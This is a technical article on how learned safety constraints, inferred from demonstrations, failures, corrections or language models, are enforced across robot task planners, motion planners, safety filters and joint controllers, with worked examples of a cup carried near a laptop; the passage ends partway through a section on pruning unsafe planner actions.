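# Enforcing Learned Safety Constraints in Robot Motion Planners and Low-Level Controllers

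## Constraints, planners and controllers

A learned safety constraint is a limit on a robot's states or actions that software infers from data, such as human demonstrations, recorded failures, a user's corrections or a language model's answers. Engineers can write limits by hand for facts about the machine, such as how far each joint can turn, but this works badly for limits that depend on what the objects in a room are, because someone would have to write one for every problematic pair of objects. Enforcing a learned constraint means carrying it from the model that infers it to the motors, through several layers of software that run at very different speeds.

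### A cup, a laptop and a person

Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup of water across a table, past an open laptop and a person's hand. Ordinary collision checking permits a path 20 cm above the keyboard because the cup touches nothing, but most people would object to that path. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that accounts for such objections on a Franka FR3, a seven-joint arm. They queried a language model (GPT-4o) about each object on the table, given what the arm was holding. For a cup of water near a laptop, the model classified "above" as an unsafe position and returned that the arm should approach with caution and the robot's hand should not rotate freely. It returned no such restrictions for a dry sponge.

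The software applies these answers in different ways. "Above" becomes a hard constraint, which the robot may not violate even to do the task better. If a command would take the hand into the column of space over the laptop, the software changes the command, however long the detour. The limit on rotation becomes a soft constraint, which the robot may violate at a penalty that is weighed against the task. Tilting is what spills the water, but Brunke and colleagues found that softening the rotation limit made the optimiser less likely to run out of permitted commands. The choice is defensible, because the hard constraint should keep a spill off the laptop anyway. "Caution" adjusts the hard constraint by lowering the speed at which the hand may approach the edge of the column.

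In their scene with a laptop and books, the arm with the cup broke at least one limit in 59% of time steps with no safeguard, in 42% with a safeguard that covered only geometry, and in none with the full system. The system itself had produced these limits, so the result is good evidence that it enforces them but no evidence that the language model picked the right ones.

Their scenes held only static objects, so the person is an addition. A limit on how hard the arm may press on the hand is an obvious hard constraint, and a preference for moving slowly near the person is a natural soft one. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes force limits that are stated in plain language ("do not exceed 5 N on cable") and then converted into formal constraints in a safety layer.

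### States, actions and the constraint function

The state, usually written $x$, is the set of variables sufficient to describe the robot and its surroundings and to predict what they do next. In the cup example, it includes the joint angles and speeds, the cup's pose, and the positions of the laptop and the hand. An action $u$ is what the robot can set in each control cycle, which in the FR3 system is seven joint velocities. At higher levels of the software, a candidate action is any option that a planner is still evaluating, which may be a symbolic step such as "carry the cup to the shelf", a complete trajectory, or a short sequence of motor targets.

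A constraint function $h$ turns a limit into a number. It is zero or positive where the state meets the constraint and negative where the state breaks it. Brunke and colleagues fit a smooth closed surface around the laptop and the space over it. In a simplified version that ignores height, with $p$ and $q$ the horizontal distances from the laptop's centre and $a$ and $b$ the half-widths of the column,

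$$h(x) = \left(\frac{p}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{q}{b}\right)^2 - 1 .$$

With half-widths of 20 cm, a cup 30 cm to one side of the centre has $h = 1.25$, a cup at the edge has $h = 0$, and a cup 10 cm from the centre has $h = -0.75$. The value of $h$ is not a distance in metres. For the force limit, $h(x) = F_{\max} - F$, where $F$ is the measured contact force.

The hard form of a constraint is then

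$$h(x_k) \ge 0 \quad \text{at every step } k,$$

and a typical soft form adds a penalty to the task cost $J$, which might be the time the job takes:

$$\text{minimise} \quad J + w \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\, -h(x_k)\bigr).$$

The weight $w$ determines how much a violation adds to $J$. Suppose the detour around the laptop adds 2 units to $J$, while the shortcut breaks the limit by 0.1 for ten steps. The violation adds 1 unit at $w = 1$, so the robot takes the shortcut, but 5 units at $w = 5$, so it goes around. The soft form does not forbid the shortcut at any finite weight.

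A robot that meets the hard form now may violate it a moment later. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states that are not themselves failures, from a safe set, which contains states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. A cup 2 cm outside the column and moving towards it at full speed is in the constraint set but not the safe set. Enforcement therefore has to limit how fast $h$ falls as well as its value, which is the idea behind control barrier functions. Hsu and colleagues also caution that a check at each step does not cover the time between steps.

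Learning papers often use "soft" in another sense, for a limit on the average or total over an episode (one attempt at the task). Such a limit has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k c(x_k)\Bigr] \le d,$$

where $c$ is 1 whenever $h$ is negative and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a budget. With a budget of 25 steps, a robot that acts 20 times a second may hold the cup over the laptop for 1.25 seconds in every episode. It may also behave perfectly in nine episodes and spend 12.5 seconds over the laptop in the tenth. The budget itself can be strict, and the optimiser may have no right to trade it for speed, yet it gives this particular laptop little protection. A paper that reports "constraint satisfaction" may mean either the budget or the per-step limit.

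Probabilistic limits can also be looser than they look. Hsu and colleagues distinguish a bound on the chance of ever failing from a bound that applies to each step separately. If failures are independent, a 0.1% chance of failure per step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 steps.

### From an instruction to a torque

Now let a user tell the robot to put the cup on the shelf behind the laptop.

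The task planner receives that sentence together with camera images and outputs a list of steps: grasp the cup, carry it to the shelf, set it down. In recent systems the planner is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a Google DeepMind model that plans the steps, directs a second model to carry them out and tracks progress. The planning model can also stop the robot when someone comes too close. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) writes this division as two functions. The high-level function, $\pi_{\text{VLM}}(l \mid o, I)$, picks an instruction $l$ for the next step from the observation $o$ and the overall task $I$. The low-level function, $\pi_{\text{VLA}}(a \mid o, l)$, picks the robot action $a$ from $o$ and $l$.

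Some designers give the language model less control. In the pouring system of *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), the language layer can only fill in a typed request that contains no poses or paths. Separate software checks the request, maps it to a motion template and moves the arm only after a collision check.

The next layer turns one step into motion, and it comes in two kinds. A motion planner takes the current joint angles, a goal pose and a map of obstacles, and computes a timed trajectory. It can test a whole path before the arm moves, so the column over the laptop can go into the map alongside the real obstacles. Planning has become very fast. *cuRoboV2* (2026) reports 35 ms per plan on a desktop graphics card, or 42 ms when the planner also accounts for forces and masses. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026) reports a mean of 4.4 ms on a newer card, with a 3 kg load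 and limits on motor torque.

The alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. Most current VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from one run of the network. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLALagBench* that the robot may execute only the first part of a chunk before switching to a newer one, which lets new images influence the motion sooner. A VLA can handle tasks that are hard to state as a goal pose, but it provides no explicit path through a map to inspect. A classical planner and a VLA can also share a task. In *SkipVLA* (2026), the planner moves the arm to the right place and the VLA then performs the skill, such as placing an object.

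The tracking controller receives the trajectory or chunk and converts it into closely spaced joint targets. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a wheeled humanoid on which this layer computes joint motions from body and hand targets while respecting joint limits and avoiding self-collisions. The filter of Brunke and colleagues also acts at about this level. It takes the joint velocities that would produce the requested hand motion and passes on the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints.

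At the bottom, the joint controller compares each target with the measured joint and computes a torque. For joint $j$, Tao and colleagues use

$$\tau_j = k_{p,j}(q_j^{\star} - q_j) + k_{d,j}(\dot q_j^{\star} - \dot q_j) + \tau_{g,j} + \tau_j^{\text{ff}},$$

where $q_j^{\star}$ and $q_j$ are the desired and actual angles, the dotted terms are the corresponding speeds, $\tau_{g,j}$ cancels gravity and $\tau_j^{\text{ff}}$ is any extra torque that another module requests. The gains $k_p$ and $k_d$ make the joint behave like a spring and a damper. Suppose $k_p$ is 50 N m per radian and the joint is stuck 0.1 radians short of its target. The spring term supplies 5 N m, which is a push of 10 N at a hand half a metre from the joint. The equation gives the same push whether the arm is pressing a lid shut or pressing on somebody's fingers.

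Zhang and Deng (2026) point out in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that nearly all imitation-learning and VLA policies output positions, and that this output does not include the conversion to torque. The output of most policies therefore cannot directly specify a limit on force. Engineers have to add the limit below the policy, through force sensing, compliant hardware or torque limits.

### How fast each layer runs

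Published rates exist for several complete robots. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a two-module VLA that the company deployed on a humanoid. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with a learned controller beneath its learned policy. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) runs a VLA on a UR3 industrial arm, and Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* documents the inputs and outputs of the arms used in many research laboratories.

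| Robot | Layer | Receives | Passes on | Rate or time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier GR-1 humanoid | Vision-language module | Images, instruction | Features for the action module | 10 Hz | *GR00T N1* |
| Fourier GR-1 humanoid | Action module | Those features, robot state | Chunks of 16 actions | 120 Hz; 63.9 ms per chunk | *GR00T N1* |
| YAM arm | Motion planner | Goal, obstacles, load | Trajectory | About 60 ms per pick-and-drop cycle | *cuRoboV2-Fast* |
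| UR3 arm | VLA | Images, instruction | Chunks of actions | 25 Hz | *Differentiate-and-Inject* |
| UR3 arm | Robot interface | Interpolated actions | Arm motion | 125 Hz | *Differentiate-and-Inject* |
| Figure humanoid | Policy ("System 1") | Cameras, touch, joint state, goals | Joint targets | 200 Hz | Figure |
| Figure humanoid | Whole-body controller ("System 0") | Joint targets, joint state, base motion | Actuator commands | 1,000 Hz | Figure |
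| Franka arm | Control interface | Torque, joint or hand commands | Arm motion, joint and force readings | 1,000 Hz | Franka Robotics |

The YAM figure is calculated from a 5.93-second cycle, of which planning took 1.0%. Papers also use layer names differently. *NebulaVLA* (2026) calls a module that runs at about 20 Hz a "low-level controller", although it is about fifty times slower than the loops in the bottom rows.

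The rates in the table differ from latency, which is the time from a change in the world to the robot's physical response. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) likewise distinguishes the frequency of an output trajectory from the frequency of control. *GR00T N1* gives 120 actions a second, but each chunk takes 63.9 ms to compute, so new images can affect the motion at most about 16 times a second. On the UR3, software expands each action into five evenly spaced sub-steps to get from 25 Hz to 125 Hz, which makes the motion smoother but adds no information about the scene. The arm also finishes every chunk before the VLA processes another image.

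### Slow layers with cameras, fast layers without

The central design problem is that the models that can identify a laptop and relate it to a cup of water are large and slow, while the loops fast enough to stop a motor within a few milliseconds work from joint angles, speeds and torques. Figure's System 0 has no camera input. The Franka interface returns estimates of external force a thousand times a second, but they don't indicate whether the force comes from a shelf or a person. Figure's *Helix*, which introduced the company's earlier model, described the same trade-off between vision-language models, which are general but slow, and policies that map vision directly to motion, which are fast but narrow.

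VLAs have become much faster. *OpenHelix* (2025) cites 1 to 3 Hz for the largest version of RT-2, an early VLA. But one pass still takes 50 to 300 ms, according to Zhang and Deng, and chunks last between half a second and two seconds. If the person moves a hand into the arm's path during a chunk, only the joint controllers respond, by holding the commanded positions. In simulated tests by Wen and colleagues, just 100 ms of inference latency cut the success rate on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, even though the target moved at only 10 cm a second.

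One remedy is to give the fast part of the model fresher data. *TIDAL* (2026) stores the large network's interpretation of the scene and feeds the robot's latest joint state to a smaller action module at a higher rate. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* proposes doing the same with force-sensor data, at up to 480 Hz. Both speed up the robot's response to its joint or force readings, but the interpretation of the scene still updates only when the large network runs.

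The other remedy is to have the slow layer write the constraint in a form that a fast layer can evaluate. In Brunke and colleagues' system, the language model answers its questions beforehand, and fitting software turns the answers into the parameters of $h$. The filter then evaluates $h$ 45 times a second without calling the language model again. *From Words to Safety* (2025) takes a similar approach for mobile robots. A language module fills in constraint templates, and a perception module tracks the positions of the named objects. A filter then enforces those constraints while the robot moves, changing the original commands as little as possible.

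The weak point of the handover is that $h$ is only as current as the map it relies on. Brunke and colleagues built each map from 50 to 200 images before the arm moved. If someone then slides the laptop half a metre to the left, the filter keeps the cup away from the empty patch of table where the laptop was and lets it pass over the keyboard. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that improving safety at one layer does not guarantee the safety of the complete system, and a correct filter working from an outdated map is a clear example.

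## Learning a constraint from data

A safety filter enforces whatever $h$ it receives, so its protection can be no better than the data and assumptions behind $h$. Most research on learned constraints starts from demonstrations, in which a person does the task safely while sensors record the motion. Safe demonstrations contain no examples of what is forbidden. When someone carries the cup around the laptop, the recording contains no spill, so software has to infer the constraint from the detour.

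### What a detour reveals

If the expert did not take a shorter path that was available, something on that path was probably forbidden. Suppose the table is a grid of three rows and four columns. A straight move to the next cell has length 1, and a diagonal move has length $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The cup starts in B1 and has to reach B4, and the expert carries it through A2 and A3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
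|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | expert | expert | |
| **B** | start | ? | ? | goal |
| **C** | | | | |

The expert's path is 1.41 + 1 + 1.41 = 3.83 long, while the straight path through B2 and B3 is 3 long. If the expert wanted the shortest permitted path, then B2, B3, or both must be forbidden. We can't infer from this demonstration whether any cells in row C are forbidden, because the path through C2 and C3 is also 3.83 long and the expert had no reason to prefer it.

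A different task can narrow this down. Suppose the expert next carries the cup from A3 to C3. If the cup goes straight through B3, that cell is permitted and B2 must be the forbidden one. If it goes around through B4, a path of length 2.83 instead of 2, B3 is forbidden and B2 remains uncertain.

### From detours to an unsafe region

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this inference into an algorithm for robots that move through continuous space. The algorithm infers the set of unsafe states from the demonstrations, given the robot's dynamics, its control limits, the start and goal of each task, and the cost that the demonstrator was minimising.

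The algorithm first uses hit-and-run sampling to find trajectories that the robot could physically execute and that have a lower cost than the demonstration. The sampler starts from one such trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance without leaving the lower-cost set, and repeats. Every sample reaches the goal at a lower cost than the expert's demonstration, so it must violate the unknown constraint somewhere.

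Knowing that a 50-step trajectory violates the constraint somewhere gives only weak evidence against any one of its states. Chou and colleagues therefore also hold most of the demonstration fixed and resample short pieces of it. If a resampled trajectory scores better on the task objective than the safe demonstration and differs from it at a single waypoint, the changed waypoint must be unsafe.

An integer program then combines the evidence. It divides the space into cells $z_1, \dots, z_G$ and gives each cell a value $O(z_i)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The values must satisfy

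$$\sum_{z_i \in \text{demonstration } j} O(z_i) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z_i \in \text{cheaper trajectory } k} O(z_i) \ge 1$$

for every demonstration $j$ and every sampled trajectory $k$. In the table example, these become $O(A2) + O(A3) = 0$ and $O(B2) + O(B3) \ge 1$, leaving out the start and goal cells, which are safe anyway. Usually many assignments satisfy all the conditions. To find out which cells are certain, the software sets each cell to "safe" in turn and checks whether any solution survives. If none does, that cell must be unsafe.

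A 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region has $2^{25}$ (about 33.6 million) possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations alone reduced these to 256, and adding trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations reduced them to 3. No further demonstration could distinguish between the last three, because no task has a path with a lower objective value that passes through only one of the two uncertain cells.

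The output is a region, which a motion planner can load as extra obstacles. A safety filter can use the region only after someone fits a smooth function $h$ around it. The grid is the method's main practical limit because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 20 cells per axis, a three-dimensional workspace has 8,000 cells, but the space of seven joint angles has 1.28 billion. Even for a point moving in a plane, Chou and colleagues report 11.5 minutes of sampling and 3 minutes of solving, so the learning is done offline, before the robot moves.

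The cells can also represent quantities other than position. In one test, a simulated mobile robot had to avoid slopes that would make it slip. Dividing the range of slopes into cells, instead of the map, let the algorithm recover the exact limit, 0.05, from a single demonstration. Because this limit is a threshold on slope alone, it also applies to hills where nobody has given a demonstration.

### What safe demonstrations cannot reveal

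Chou and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations can only establish the outermost shell of an unsafe region. The shell is at most $\Delta x$ thick, where $\Delta x$ is the farthest the robot can move in one time step. To conclude that a particular state caused a violation, you have to know that every other state on the trajectory is safe, so that state must lie within one step of a safe one. For a hand that moves at 0.5 m/s and is recorded 20 times a second, $\Delta x$ is 2.5 cm, so no number of demonstrations can prove that the middle of the column over the laptop is forbidden.

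A complete shell of provably unsafe states would be enough in practice, since a robot that starts outside cannot reach the middle without crossing it. But the states that can be proven unsafe often leave gaps. When the cost is path length, for instance, no state along a long straight edge can be proven unsafe, because no shorter path has only one state inside the unsafe region.

The guaranteed set is "conservative" in that, under the paper's conditions, every cell in it is unsafe. A robot, however, needs assurance that the cells it enters are safe, which the set does not provide. The cells outside it include those the expert crossed, which are safe, and those nobody visited, which may be safe or unsafe as far as the data show. A planner that treats both as free space will make false-safe errors. Chou and colleagues can fill the gaps by assuming that neighbouring cells tend to have the same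 status. This recovered the U-shaped region perfectly in one experiment, but it gives up the guarantee. A cautious planner could instead label unvisited cells separately and avoid them when it can.

### Reading a constraint from the optimality conditions

Sampling compares the demonstration with trajectories all over the workspace. It is often enough to ask whether a small change to the demonstration would have made it cheaper. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at a locally best solution of a well-behaved constrained problem, make this precise. For a trajectory $\xi$ with cost $J$ and constraint functions $h_k$, and leaving out the terms for the robot's dynamics, they are

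$$\nabla J(\xi) = \sum_k \lambda_k \nabla h_k(\xi), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \qquad h_k(\xi) \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_k h_k(\xi) = 0.$$

The numbers $\lambda_k$ are called multipliers. The first equation means that if moving in some direction would lower the cost, a constraint must block that direction. The last equation means that a multiplier can be positive only where its constraint is active, that is, exactly at its limit.

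For example, an expert moves a cup from (−30, 0) to (30, 0) past a laptop centred at (0, 0), with all distances in centimetres. The expert chooses one waypoint $p$ between the two ends, and the cost $J$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the two segments. Without the laptop, the best waypoint would be (0, 0), but the expert picks (0, 20). There $\nabla J = (0, 80)$, so moving closer to the laptop would have reduced the cost. Suppose the constraint has the form $h = \lVert p \rVert^2 - \rho$, with $\rho$ unknown. Then $\nabla h = (0, 40)$, and $\nabla J = \lambda \nabla h$ gives $\lambda = 2$. Since $\lambda$ is positive, $h$ must be zero, so $\rho = 400$ and the required clearance is 20 cm.

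If the laptop had been far from the straight line and the expert had put the waypoint at the midpoint, $\nabla J$ and $\lambda$ would both be zero. The demonstration would then show only that the required clearance is at most the distance the cup kept from the laptop.

This approach needs no grid and outputs a threshold in a formula for $h$, which a planner or filter can use directly, but an engineer has to choose the form of $h$ beforehand. If the forbidden region is L-shaped and the formula describes a circle, the best-fitting circle will either include safe space or miss part of the region.

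### Learning keypoint constraints from video

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the KKT conditions to video from a depth camera. Most earlier methods of this type needed exact state measurements and an equation for how the state changes, which are hard to get for something like a rope. Its software instead finds the objects in the first image, picks a few distinctive points on each and tracks these keypoints through the recording. The positions of the keypoints and the object centres serve as the state, and a neural network learns to predict how they move.

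The software then considers many candidate constraints of two main types:

$$h_{\text{dist}} = \lVert p - c \rVert^2 - \rho, \qquad h_{\text{angle}} = \cos^2 \alpha - \sigma,$$

where $p$ is a keypoint, $c$ is an object's centre and $\alpha$ is the angle between a line through two keypoints and a fixed axis. A cup that may tilt by at most 30° has $\sigma = 0.75$. (The squared cosine gives the same value for an upright cup and an upside-down one, though the arm would have to break the limit on the way from one to the other.) An optimiser finds the thresholds and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. It drops every candidate that was never active. It also loosens each remaining one slightly and solves again, and discards the candidate if the fit barely changes.

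The planner enforces the remaining constraints as hard inequalities, with extra clearance for errors in the predicted motion.

| Task | Trials | Error in learned clearance | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot drives around an obstacle | 5 | 2.1 cm | 4.1 s |
| Arm carries a cup around an obstacle | 5 | 4.5 cm | 4.9 s |
| Two arms pull a rope past an obstacle | 6 | 2.9 cm | 2.5 s |
| Arm picks up a cup, pours and sets it down | 5 | 2.0 cm | 3.5 s |
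| Arm moves a hammer onto a shelf | 5 | 0.4 cm | 5.4 s |

All 26 trials met the learned constraints and reached the goal. In simulation, the car and arm tasks had no violations in 1,000 trials each, while the rope met the learned constraint in 95% of 100 trials and cleared the actual obstacle in 92%. Five successes out of five are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The clearance errors also matter, because if the learned clearance is 4.5 cm too small, the arm can satisfy it in every trial and still pass 4.5 cm closer than it should.

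Clearance errors also grow with tracking errors. Qiu and colleagues added random noise to the car's keypoints and found that 1 cm of noise produced a clearance error of about 1.5 cm, while 5 cm produced an error of 7.4 cm. Missing data had much less effect. When they removed half of the observations and filled the gaps by interpolation, the error stayed below 1 cm.

Qiu and colleagues tested a baseline, MBIRL, that learns a cost from expert demonstrations but infers no hard constraints. It reached the goal in every simulated car and arm trial, but avoided the obstacle in only 7.0% of the car trials and 2.1% of the arm trials. Because they ran the baseline themselves, another group should repeat the test, but tuning is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

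Some tasks have different constraints at different stages. For example, a cup should stay upright on the way to a bowl, then tip once it is over the bowl. The optimiser can find the stage boundaries together with the thresholds. On a simulated knot-tying task, it also picked the correct sequence of stages from three candidates, but the correct sequence's residual (a measure of how badly the KKT conditions fail) was less than 1% below that of the nearest wrong one.

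### Experts who are only roughly optimal

People do not move optimally, and a method that assumes they do will treat every small deviation as meaningful. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the expert follows a trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its reward, so better trajectories are more likely. Adding a constraint excludes some trajectories and makes the remaining ones more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that excludes the most probability mass without excluding any trajectory the expert demonstrated.

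Seven three-move paths lead from B1 to B4 in the grid above. If the reward is minus the path cost, the expert's path has a probability of 12% among them without constraints. Forbidding B2 removes the straight path and two others, which raises the probability to 25%. Forbidding B3 as well raises it to 50%. Also forbidding C2 leaves only the expert's path, at 100%, although the demonstration gives no reason to think C2 is dangerous.

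Maximising likelihood alone always favours forbidding everything the expert did not do. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. On a simulated 9 × 9 grid, with a very low threshold and fewer than ten demonstrations, the algorithm matched the expert's behaviour closely but inferred many false constraints. It also missed a real one, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and nobody would have made that move even without the ban.

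The output is a list of forbidden states, actions or features. A planner that searches over discrete steps can use this list to rule out options.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning extends the idea to problems that are too large to enumerate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as alternating between two steps. The software trains a policy to do the task under the current constraints, then looks for places where that policy goes and the expert does not. It forbids those places and repeats the cycle until the policy behaves like the expert.

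Most of these methods learn hard constraints. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) instead learn a soft constraint, which limits the average total cost of a path to a budget $d$. They fix $d$ and train a neural network to output a cost $c$ for each state and action. Training raises the cost along paths taken by the policies found so far, while keeping the expert's average total within the budget. On four small simulated tasks, the mean squared error against the true constraint was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for an earlier method. If exactly one policy earns the expert's reward, the idealised algorithm provably ends with a policy that behaves like the expert. The practical version has no such proof, and neither version guarantees that the learned constraint is correct.

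A learned cost with a budget is useful for training a policy but poorly suited to a safety filter, which needs a limit for each step. An engineer could forbid every state with $c$ above 0.5, but this would be a new hard constraint that the training procedure was not designed to find.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, learn penalties instead. They start from a known task reward and estimate how much to subtract for each feature of the world to make the expert's behaviour likely. These penalties are on the same scale as the task reward, so a planner can put them straight into its objective. They also determine how long a detour the robot will take to avoid a violation. In the paper's test grid, a straight move subtracts 4 from the reward and a violation subtracts 50, so a robot that learned these values perfectly would cross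 one forbidden cell rather than make a detour of 13 extra moves. That trade-off is sensible for breaking a speed limit in an emergency, the kind of case Glazier and colleagues have in mind, but not when the forbidden cell contains a person's hand.

### Failures, corrections and language

A constraint can also be learned from recorded states that someone has labelled as acceptable or as failures, such as a spilled cup. A classifier learns the boundary between the two, and its score minus a threshold serves as $h$. This method needs no assumption about what a demonstrator was minimising, but it does need examples of failures, which are easy to produce in simulation and expensive with real laptops. The labels also mark when the water spilled, not when the spill became unavoidable, which value functions learned from failures are meant to predict.

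A person can correct a robot by pushing the arm away or taking over the controls. Liu and colleagues note that learning from such interventions helps where people cannot operate the robot well enough to demonstrate the whole task. A correction provides a comparison between the robot's motion and the one the person preferred, so it is a natural way to adjust a penalty weight or move a threshold. Its timing is imprecise because people take time to react. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and the person reacts in 0.4 seconds, the correction comes 20 cm past the point that prompted it.

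Language models can supply a rule without any recorded motion, as in Brunke and colleagues' filter. A task planner can also use the rule in words, rejecting a step such as "carry the cup over the laptop". The numbers are the least reliable part, since "keep away from the obstacle" does not specify a distance. Qiu and colleagues tested ReKep, in which a vision-language model writes constraints between keypoints. Its simulated plans avoided the obstacle in 97.7% of the arm trials but only 60.8% of the car trials and 24% of the rope trials. Poorly chosen distances could plausibly explain the lower rates, though the results do not isolate the cause.

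| Data and method | Output | Layer that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with sampled cheaper trajectories | Region of unsafe cells | Motion planner; safety filter after fitting a smooth $h$ |
| Demonstrations, with KKT conditions | Thresholds on distance and angle | Motion planner; safety filter |
| Demonstrations, with maximum likelihood | List of forbidden states, actions or features | Task planner or grid planner |
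| Demonstrations, with inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Neural cost function with a budget | Policy training |
| Demonstrations, with learned penalties | Weights | Planner's objective, as soft constraints |
| Labelled failures | Classifier or value function | Planner's check on candidate actions; safety filter |
| Human corrections | Changed weight or threshold | Planner's objective or constraints |
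| Language or vision-language model | Named rule, then $h$ from geometry | Task planner; safety filter |

None of these outputs directly limits torque. A force limit has to come from data that include force, which video of a person's hands does not record.

### Habits that look like prohibitions

Inferring a constraint from a detour depends on knowing what the expert was trying to minimise. In the grid example, suppose nothing on the table is forbidden, but the expert dislikes reaching across the middle because it blocks the view of the screen. If this dislike adds a penalty of 0.5 to the path length for each of the cells B2 and B3, the straight path totals 4.0 and the detour still totals 3.83, so the expert takes the detour. Software that assumes the expert minimises only path length will wrongly infer that B2 or B3 is forbidden, and more demonstrations from the same person will appear to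 confirm it.

Errors in the assumed cost can also hide a real prohibition. Suppose the laptop does make both cells forbidden, and an engineer who has noticed that people avoid the middle of tables adds 0.5 per cell to the assumed cost. The straight path now has an assumed cost of 4.0, which is no longer lower than the detour's, so the software learns nothing from it. The first error makes the robot slow and sometimes unable to finish a task, but this one is worse because it lets the robot carry water over a laptop.

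Liu and colleagues observe that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that algorithms usually avoid this ambiguity by treating the reward as known. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, if the expert behaves suboptimally, their method would learn alternative constraints under which the same behaviour looks optimal.

One partial remedy is to allow for a suboptimal expert. If the cost of the expert's path may be up to $1 + \delta$ times the optimum, Chou and colleagues can count a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1 + \delta$. In the grid, the detour's cost is 28% higher than the straight path's, so the detour is still evidence that the straight path is unsafe with an allowance of 10%, but not with one of 30%. They tried a related approach on people steering a simulated car around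 a box, with a 10% allowance and a gradual loss of confidence within it. The recovered region had the largest error of any experiment in the paper.

Another option is to learn the cost along with the constraint. Qiu and colleagues gave their optimiser a mixture of three possible costs for the simulated car, and it put nearly all the weight on the right one, with a clearance error of only 1.2 cm. Because the right cost was among the three, the test does not show what happens when the expert cares about something not among them, such as the view of the screen.

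K-VIL, an imitation method used as a baseline, avoided the obstacle itself in 99.7% of simulated car trials but kept the clearance inferred from the demonstrations in only 18.4%. The trajectories alone don't show whether that extra distance was a rule or just the demonstrator's comfortable margin. If it was a rule, K-VIL broke it in most trials. If it was only a comfortable margin, most of those violations were harmless, and a planner that strictly enforces it will reject safe gaps.

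Careless demonstrations, by contrast, make the learned constraint too permissive. Chou and colleagues' basic integer program and Scobee and Sastry's method both treat every demonstration as free of violations. If one person out of twenty takes a shortcut over the laptop, the cells on that shortcut become permitted. The averaged limits of Gaurav and colleagues can tolerate an occasional lapse, but they also allow the robot the same lapses.

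Recording the same people with and without the suspected hazard is probably the best available check. Scobee and Sastry used recordings of people crossing an empty floor to learn which paths they normally preferred, then looked for constraints in recordings with an obstacle in the way. A habit that appears in both sets becomes part of the reward, so only the change in behaviour counts as evidence of a constraint. With demonstrations from 16 volunteers, the algorithm correctly found the obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also marked three patches of empty floor as forbidden.

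## Removing unsafe candidate actions in the planner

A planner usually has several options for doing a task. The most direct way to enforce a learned hard constraint is to delete the options that break it before the planner chooses, which engineers call pruning. The planner then cannot pick one of them, whereas it could still pick a penalised option that saved enough time.

Most versions follow the same loop:

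```
candidates = generate N actions
permitted = []
for each action a in candidates:
    predict the states x_1, ..., x_T that a would lead to
    if h(x_k) >= margin for every k:
        add a to permitted
if permitted is empty:
    return fallback
return the action in permitted with the best task score
```

With a margin of zero, the test is the same as the hard constraint. The prediction is easy for a path planner because a path already lists the arm's future joint angles. It is much harder for an action such as pouring, because the software needs a model of how the water moves. An error in that model can be as harmful as an error in $h$.

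### Symbolic steps and action tokens

In a task planner, the candidate actions are steps such as "pick up the cup". The planner stores each step with its effects and its preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take the step. A safety test can be one more precondition, so the planner leaves the step out of its plans as long as the test fails.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose and Reorganize*, built a planner of this kind for a robot with two arms. Some of its steps run visuomotor policies, neural networks that turn camera images into arm motions. These are hard to test beforehand, because the motion varies from run to run and depends on images that the cameras have not taken yet. Chen and colleagues instead replay each policy's demonstrations in simulation and record all the space that the arms and the objects they handle pass through. They then store the distance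 from every small cube of the workspace to this swept volume. If $d_i$ is the smallest stored distance for any part of another object $i$ on the table, the test is

$$h = \min_i d_i - 3\text{ cm} \ge 0.$$

A failed test identifies the object in the way and its position. The test can pass only if that object moves, so the planner adds a step to move it. In one trial on the real robot, a toy plunger stood in the middle of the table, where the two arms were about to wipe a cup. The planner added a step to put the plunger somewhere safe before running the wiping policy. A separate precondition checks whether an arm can reach an object. When a cup sleeve lay beyond the left arm's reach, the planner added a step to bring it closer. Before each step, the robot looks at the scene again and replans the details, so the tests do not depend on the objects' starting positions.

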